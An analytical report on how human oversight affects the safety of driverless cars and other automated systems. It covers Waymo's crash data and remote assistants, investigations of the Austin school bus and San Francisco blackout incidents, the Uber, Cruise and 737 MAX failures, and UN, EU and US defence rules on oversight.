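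Waymo's crash counts exclude crashes in which its car isn't touched, such as when two other cars collide while avoiding a Waymo car that stopped without warning. Waymo excludes them because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. Crash rates also don't include delays to emergency services, which is one reason *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls lower rates of severe harm only a starting point.

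#### The choice of human driver

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo considers this the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and the IIHS used it too. A passenger who would otherwise have travelled with a sober, attentive driver may want a stricter benchmark. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

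Insurance records offer a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference. The group driving recent models still includes drunk drivers.

Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it will take years to know how the technology affects safety at scale. He adds that even if Waymo's claims are correct, they don't apply to other companies.

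#### Empty cars

A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 19% of these caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers aboard. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21. The rate would still be about a third of the human rate. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

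Empty driving also adds traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, so each mile with a passenger requires almost two miles of driving. For someone who would otherwise have driven themselves, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a reduction of about 64% per trip. The comparison with a human taxi driver is more favorable to Waymo, since human taxis also travel empty.

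### The people who still help

Nobody sits at the wheel in these miles, but Waymo's remote assistants are still involved. About 70 were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of the assistants work overseas, some in the Philippines, and those abroad need a local driving licence rather than an American one.

The senator's staff also asked seven companies how long information takes to travel between a vehicle and an assistant. The answers below are one-way times in milliseconds.

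| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | not published |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | refused or gave none | refused or gave none |

These delays matter most for remote driving, where a delay of 300 milliseconds is dangerous, according to research cited by Markey's office. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers more than three metres in that time. Tesla allows its staff to drive its cars remotely, but only at up to 10 miles an hour, at which speed a car would cover 1.3 metres in the same time.

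When a remote assistant answers a question from a stationary car, a half-second round-trip delay is short compared with the time the assistant needs to understand the scene. The greater danger is that the scene changes while the assistant is thinking. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

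Waymo and six other companies won't say how often their cars need remote help. Waymo says that remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with good industry practice. But neither point shows how many crashes the remote assistants prevent.

Remote assistants could matter even if they very rarely prevent a crash. Suppose Waymo's 3,000 cars each work ten hours a day and ask for help once an hour, and that one request in 100,000 prevents an injury crash. The assistants would then prevent about 110 such crashes a year. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have about 140 injury crashes a year with their help and 250 without it, compared with nearly 800 for human drivers over the same distance. Without assistants, the fleet would still be much safer than human drivers, but its injury crash rate would be almost 80% higher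 than with them. The real effect could be much smaller, or negative if assistants give bad advice, and outsiders cannot estimate it without the request rate.

### What the record cannot separate

Waymo's crash rate depends on its whole service, which includes the driving software, remote assistants, detailed maps, depot staff who maintain the cars, and managers who decide where and in what weather the cars may drive. It also depends on where the cars drove, which in these results was on surface streets in five areas with mild winters.

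Simulation and uncertainty estimates contributed to this result, but the overall crash record doesn't show how much. Waymo tests every release against a set of safety criteria before using it, and describes its crash record as an after-the-fact check on that process. The record is good evidence that the process as a whole has worked so far. It would look the same whether most of the dangerous faults were found in simulation or by engineers in supervised driving, and it can't be used to separate the effect of calibration from that of cautious driving rules.

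Companies could separate some of these contributions with data they already hold or could collect. They could publish the crash rate that simulation predicted for each release alongside the actual rate on the road. To test calibration, they could group decisions by the car's stated confidence and report how often each group led to a near miss. They could also record what the car would have done each time it asked for help if nobody had answered, then simulate the outcome, although this result would again be subject to the gap between simulation and reality.

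The most direct way to measure how an on-board human affects safety would be to compare the same software with and without a supervisor in the driver's seat. The IIHS study includes 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes that happened under supervision, but Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate. Supervised cars also tend to be used for testing new software and new areas, which would bias a simple comparison against supervision.

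### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Other companies are even harder to judge without mileage data. The IIHS study found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. This is fewer than Waymo's 64, but Cruise might have driven a small fraction of Waymo's distance or most of it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that crash rates cannot be known for companies that do not report their miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise reports that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims.

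Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin with employees aboard as safety monitors. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) discusses an estimate by the journalist Fred Lambert that these cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. If the estimate is right, having a person on board did not make an immature system as safe as an ordinary driver. But such an estimate depends heavily on which crashes it counts. Companies must report minor bumps that most drivers would never report, and in the IIHS study 78% of the reported crashes were of this kind. If the human figure covers only crashes reported to the police, removing the same share from Tesla's count would erase the fourfold difference.

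A human monitor prevents some crashes that the software would have caused, so a supervised car's crash rate is a poor guide to how safely it would drive alone.

Tesla's record without a monitor is too short to show how safe its cars are. The company has confirmed about 380,000 driverless miles in roughly its first year of service. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 0.08 serious crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would provide almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury.

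### Metros and delivery drones

Some railways ran trains with no driver or attendant on board long before driverless taxis existed. Lille opened such a metro in 1983, and Paris later converted Line 1, one of its busiest, to run the same way. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep other traffic off the track, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in place, so these trains do not need to recognise a hesitating pedestrian or an officer's hand signals.

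The signalling system lets each train travel up to a certain point, and the train brakes automatically if it is about to pass it. A train moving at 20 metres a second that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 200 metres to stop. If the system always keeps at least that distance clear, with a margin for delays and wet rails, it can prevent collisions between trains without predicting what anyone will do. Engineers can prove this much as they can the emergency braking rule described earlier. The proof is more useful on a metro because the operator controls the conditions it assumes.

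Stopping is safer on a metro line than in a road junction because the signals hold the following train back. But a train with a fire on board should usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. Metros without staff on their trains still have people in control rooms who can speak to passengers, and others who can travel to a broken-down train.

Delivery drones rely on different restrictions. Companies such as Wing and Zipline fly small aircraft along planned routes, above most obstacles, and ground them in bad weather. The drones can lower a parcel on a line or drop it by parachute, which avoids landing among people. There is no one on board to be hurt, and a light aircraft generally does less damage than a car if it fails. One pilot can therefore supervise several drones while software handles the routine flying.

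A drone has less protection from its surroundings than a metro train. It shares the air with helicopters and other drones, and it can't simply stop when something goes wrong, because it needs power to hover and somewhere clear to land. Operators therefore choose landing places in advance, keep battery power in reserve and limit where the drones may fly. A low injury rate would partly reflect these precautions and the small size of the aircraft, so it wouldn't show that the same software could safely fly passengers.

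Both industries removed the person on board largely by reducing the situations that could require one. Robotaxi companies do some of this by avoiding snow or confining their cars to mapped streets. But they cannot keep other people off the road, as platform doors keep passengers off the track, so their cars still have to deal with whatever those people do.

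## Investigations of particular failures

Investigators can sometimes determine why a particular car failed and whether a person could have prevented it, which crash totals can't show. They have examined recent failures of Waymo's cars in Austin and San Francisco, and older ones involving Uber, Cruise and Boeing. Four questions help to compare these cases: had engineers foreseen the situation in testing, did the system detect its own uncertainty, could a person have helped, and what did the person do?

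### The school bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September.

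On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

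Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in such incidents, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing listed 12 citations and no collisions.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lists 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. Five of these violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the updates, since Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November.

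The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told Ekbatani (2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or three more violations followed.

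### The wrong answer on 12 January

The best-documented of the later incidents happened just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the bus.

1. A school bus stopped on a four-lane road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
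2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The stationary Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

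Nobody was hurt. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the investigators have, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agency's preliminary account leaves out what the assistant could see, how long the assistant took to answer and why the answer was wrong.

Even so, the account is enough to answer most of the four questions. Waymo's engineers had foreseen stopped school buses, and the car detected its uncertainty in time and stayed where it was. The remote assistant could easily have helped, since the lights were flashing in daylight and the car did not need to move quickly. But the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The recall addressed a different fault, in which the software itself wrongly calculated that the car should move. Waymo's recall report describes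 no change to remote assistance.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already asked Waymo, on 3 December, how a car or a remote assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer was due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

This incident made the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubt that cars would ignore unsafe advice. But a car can reject an answer only if it has evidence that the answer is wrong. Its own estimate could provide that evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the car was 90% confident that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. If the assistant answers "No", either the signals are active and the assistant is wrong, or they are inactive and the assistant is right.

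- The signals are active and the assistant is wrong: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018
- The signals are off and the assistant is right: 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098

The chance that the signals are active is therefore 0.018/0.116, or about 16%. That is far too high to justify driving past a bus with children around it when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. If a second assistant judged the scene independently and also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4%. Waymo hasn't published whether or how its cars combine an assistant's answer with their own estimate.

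The NTSB is also examining two later incidents, one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route and one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The inquiry has made no finding yet. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

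### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, treating them as four-way stops. At first the cars had little trouble. But as the outage continued into the evening, they met more dead signals and sent more requests for confirmation to human assistants, who fell behind, leaving cars waiting at junctions. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's head of product for driving behaviour, gave this account at a city hearing in March, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

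Waymo at first refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later released some figures, which *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of them the car eventually drove on. Staff or emergency crews had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

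The stalled cars delayed emergency crews. One held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked the way to the burning substation, so firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., because suspending the service did not free the cars already stuck.

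#### What Waymo had foreseen

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dead traffic lights and given the cars a sensible rule for them. The company says the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts. It had not prepared adequately for hundreds of cars sending requests at once, the kind of surge that the staffing calculations above predict. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

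During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the same hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. The city says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help has reached a minimal risk condition, and argues that if it hasn't, Level 3 might describe it better than Level 4. On this view the failure lay partly in the cars, because a Level 4 vehicle is supposed to reach safety without needing a response from anyone.

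#### Whether the cars needed the help

The cars did flag uncertainty, but some may have blocked a junction while waiting for permission they didn't need. Waymo noted in a filing to the state regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether a car needed the assistant's help to proceed.

Remote assistants could have helped if they had answered quickly, but most of them could not move a stopped car. Only a US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could do that, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In at least four incidents, emergency workers recorded moving a stalled car themselves.

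#### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, presumably with fewer requests for confirmation. The company has also kept a line open to the city for large emergencies, trained more hotline staff and started sorting problems by urgency.

Telling a car about a power cut helps by reducing its uncertainty. Suppose its cameras detect no lit lamp at a junction. On an ordinary day, the lights might be dead in half of such cases and hidden behind a lorry in the other half. If the car has been told that the district has no power, it can reasonably assign a 99% probability to the lights being dead. It then has less reason to ask a human for help, even if its threshold for asking stays the same.

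But Waymo also said that it was changing the confirmation procedure to suit its larger fleet, which may mean a lower threshold. Whether this is safe depends on how often assistants had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo hasn't published that figure. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as one in about 2,300 under the 3/n bound. The crossings all took place on one day, and assistants helped some of the cars.

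The four-way-stop rule doesn't cover every situation in a power cut either. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that followed the rule there would be ignoring an officer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, reached the opposite conclusion to Waymo's. She called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

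### The death in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report (2019) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

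Changing labels are a sign of uncertainty, but the software didn't treat them as one. It issued no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to react.

The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one.

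A much simpler system might also have saved Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the braking system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

### The Cruise dragging

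In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over. After stopping, it pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (2024). They found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was supposed to move out of traffic. The attempt to reach a minimal risk condition therefore caused the second injury. One camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not track her.

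Remote staff had no chance to intervene because the car moved within seconds. A driver on board probably would have helped. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay put after similar collisions. California's regulators took away its permit, and the company eventually shut down.

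### The 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Each aircraft had a second sensor that gave normal readings, but MCAS used only one sensor at a time and did not compare the two.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counteract it with a standard procedure, and Boeing had tested this in a simulator. But according to the NTSB's recommendations to the US aviation regulator (2019), those tests triggered MCAS without simulating the broken sensor that activated it in the real flights. That sensor also set off a stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms, and Boeing had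 left MCAS out of their manuals.

Boeing had evidence that its assumption was optimistic. A US House of Representatives committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The take-over experiments described earlier found similar variation among drivers.

Still, pilots could sometimes handle the fault. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The crew on the next flight did not find that solution. In the second crash, the pilots did switch off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the controls by hand.

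Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It also acts only once for each event, and the pilots can always overpower it.

### Comparing the cases

The answers for Austin in January are preliminary. No agency has published a final report on the autumn incidents or the power cut, so the answers for those come largely from Waymo and the city.

| Case | Foreseen in testing? | Did the system register doubt? | Could a person have helped? | What did the person do? |
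|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, autumn 2025 | School buses, but apparently not the effect of the update | Not according to Waymo's account | Yes, by keeping the car stopped | Waymo's account mentions nobody |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | Gave the wrong answer |
| San Francisco power cut | Dead signals, but not so many requests at once | Yes, perhaps too often | Yes, with a quick answer | Answered late, while emergency crews moved some cars |
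| Uber, 2018 | No | No, despite the changing labels | Yes | Looked at a phone |
| Cruise, 2023 | Collisions, but apparently not a person under the car | No | Yes, on board | Nobody was on board |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS acting wrongly, but not with the other alarms | No | Yes, with a fast diagnosis | One crew recovered and two did not |

The Cruise case is the best argument for human oversight, because almost any driver would have kept the car stopped after feeling an impact. It supports having a person on board but gives little support for remote assistance. One 737 MAX crew landed safely despite a fault, which also supports human oversight, although two other crews with the same fault could not save their aircraft.

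The argument for better engineering is strong in the Uber and Boeing cases. Both companies relied on a person to make up for a weakness that existing equipment could have reduced, through automatic braking in Uber's case and a comparison of two sensors in Boeing's. The autumn incidents in Austin also began with a software fault, but violations continued after the update, which is a reason to doubt that engineers can always correct an error across the whole fleet with a single fix.

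The January incident supports neither side. The car detected its uncertainty and requested a person's input in good time, as deferral is supposed to work, but the resulting manoeuvre was still illegal and dangerous. The power cut is harder to classify because it counts against requiring a person's approval for routine decisions, yet the city still needed people to move the stranded cars.

In both recent cases, a simple rule would have worked better than asking an assistant: stay stopped for the bus, and treat the dead signal as a four-way stop. These cases don't show that asking is usually a mistake, because when an assistant's answer prevents a crash, there is no crash to investigate.

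### Why investigations don't give rates

The January incident shows that a Waymo car can act on a wrong answer. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting the right answers.

Investigators are also much more likely to hear about some failures than others. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing a car break the law. A city may therefore have no reports because it has fewer cameras rather than safer cars.

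Even Austin's count doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, which suggests about 3,500 by mid-January, halfway through the school year. Waymo's cars made 24 of these, or about 0.7%. Waymo believes its cars did better than human drivers, which would be true if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, which would be true if their share was about 0.07%.

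The finding that most incidents came after the update is similarly ambiguous. Suppose there were ten incidents a month in the two months before the update was complete, and the update then cut the rate by three-quarters. There would be 20 incidents before it and about 22 in the next nine school months, so most would come afterwards even though the update had worked fairly well, though not completely. Growth of the fleet would complicate the comparison further.

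NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed to calculate an incident rate. The answer is not public, and NHTSA also withheld the total number of incidents as confidential in its latest filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

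## What regulators accept in place of a human, and who answers for harm

Regulators have to decide in advance whether a system may run without anybody watching, and their rules show what governments and their technical experts are willing to accept. Their acceptance doesn't prove that a system is safe, because delegates negotiate the rules with one another and with industry, and no manufacturer has yet had time to build a safety record under the newest ones.

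### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US all support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The rules come in two versions because governments let cars onto the market in different ways. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and UN Regulation 185 gives these authorities a common basis for approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the matching Global Technical Regulation 26 serves as a template for national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each government starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous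 Vehicles* (2026) calls it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its regulations.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Neither version makes constant human supervision a general condition of approval. The manufacturer has to provide other safeguards.

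| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures for finding and controlling risks, from development until the vehicles leave service |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that each gives credible results |
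| Monitoring in service | Investigate and report safety problems after release, and use the findings to reassess hazards |
| Data storage | Record safety-related data so that others can examine what the system did |

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car gives way to pedestrians at night. As evidence, it might submit 10,000 simulated crossings, track tests that repeat a sample of them, and records from supervised driving. The regulator judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

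But the authority has no numerical pass mark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft required the car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Without mileage figures for such drivers, the authority can't convert this standard into a crash rate. Sidley notes that other requirements are also qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

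The drafters chose this approach deliberately. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher who worked on the rules, called this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

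Regulators have good reasons to accept a safety case instead of setting fixed tests. If they published 50 tests, engineers could tune a car to pass them and learn little about how it handles anything else. A safety case can also cover hazards specific to one design. But the manufacturer chooses which claims to make and what evidence to present, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

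#### How the rules treat simulation

The rules accept simulation as evidence but require manufacturers to show that it is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal, which delegates received two weeks before the vote, that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For example, results from a simulator that models only dry roads couldn't support a claim about braking on wet leaves. Requiring this documentation is a sensible response to the evidence on the reality gap, although manufacturers can document only the limitations they know about.

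Draft guidance from spring 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises, lets an authority judge how well the tests cover the operating domain by looking at the surroundings, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself. The guidance also lets authorities use simulation for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims, if the tests stay within what the simulator can represent. However, an authority that uses the manufacturer's own simulator may repeat the manufacturer's mistakes.

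#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring vehicles in service can reveal problems that the tests missed, but some of the evidence will be crashes, so the European Commission wants manufacturers to track warning signs as well. In October 2026 it presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which is among the papers for the next phase of work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

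A fleet operator could use such measures to notice that a new software version follows other cars too closely before it causes many crashes. They would be less useful for a fault like the one in Austin, where a car could pass a school bus illegally without coming near another vehicle.

The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but sees them as a beginning. Its advocacy director cautioned in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

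### The remote assistants the rules barely describe

The UN delegates left most questions about remote assistance for later. Regulation 185's draft text referred to remote activities 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination means disabling the driving system until someone lifts the order. In May 2026, the drafting group listed remote assistance among the matters the original rules did not address. A later list, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, puts it among existing provisions that need amendment or improvement.

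This gap matters because manufacturers may rely on remote staff to meet other requirements. Under the draft guidance, a car should have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road-safety officials. The manufacturer may use remote intervention for this or let the official drive the car. A car could stop at a dark junction where an officer is waving traffic through and wait for a person elsewhere to interpret the signals. The safety of that arrangement depends on how soon the person answers and how often they are right. The 2026 Senate inquiry found that outsiders usually can't check either.

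Several of the October papers address this gap. The UK proposed separating remote assistance from remote driving, remote termination and fleet management. It also proposed considering new requirements for what a car must do when expected help doesn't arrive. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Together, these proposals could have covered much of what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut.

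The UK also asked for a clearer definition of the minimal risk condition. The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which seems to describe a car stopped in a live traffic lane more accurately.

The next phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the mandate the group requested allows until January 2029 for final drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance, and plans to accept comments until July 2027. Companies may therefore operate large remote centres for years before regulators agree on what those centres must achieve.

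### Laws that keep a human requirement

The UN takes a very different approach to driver assistance, where a person is still driving. Its rule, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, states that these systems might not fully comply with every country's traffic rules. The driver remains responsible, and the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate" for this shortcoming. The rule also identifies overreliance as a risk. So regulators accept human attention as a remedy for a known weakness in the software, even though experiments suggest that drivers' attention may also be unreliable.

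#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The required measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains.

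The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after developers have met these requirements. Better engineering therefore doesn't remove the duty to provide oversight, though it may reduce how much is needed.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirmed 5% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 0.25% of them. The figure could be close to 5% if the same blurred photographs misled both people.

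Inspectors can easily check that a system has a stop button, but they would need experiments with realistic errors to find out whether the overseer would press it in time. Overriding a very accurate system can also add more errors than it removes.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet because EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

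Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to their own safety legislation. The 2026 law moved machinery into the same category, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The EU can therefore require human oversight of recruitment software while supporting UN rules that let a car drive with nobody watching.

#### US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

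The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, although it is often thought to.

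Developers must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, a deferral rule requires it to stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials normally review the weapon before development and again before the military fields it.

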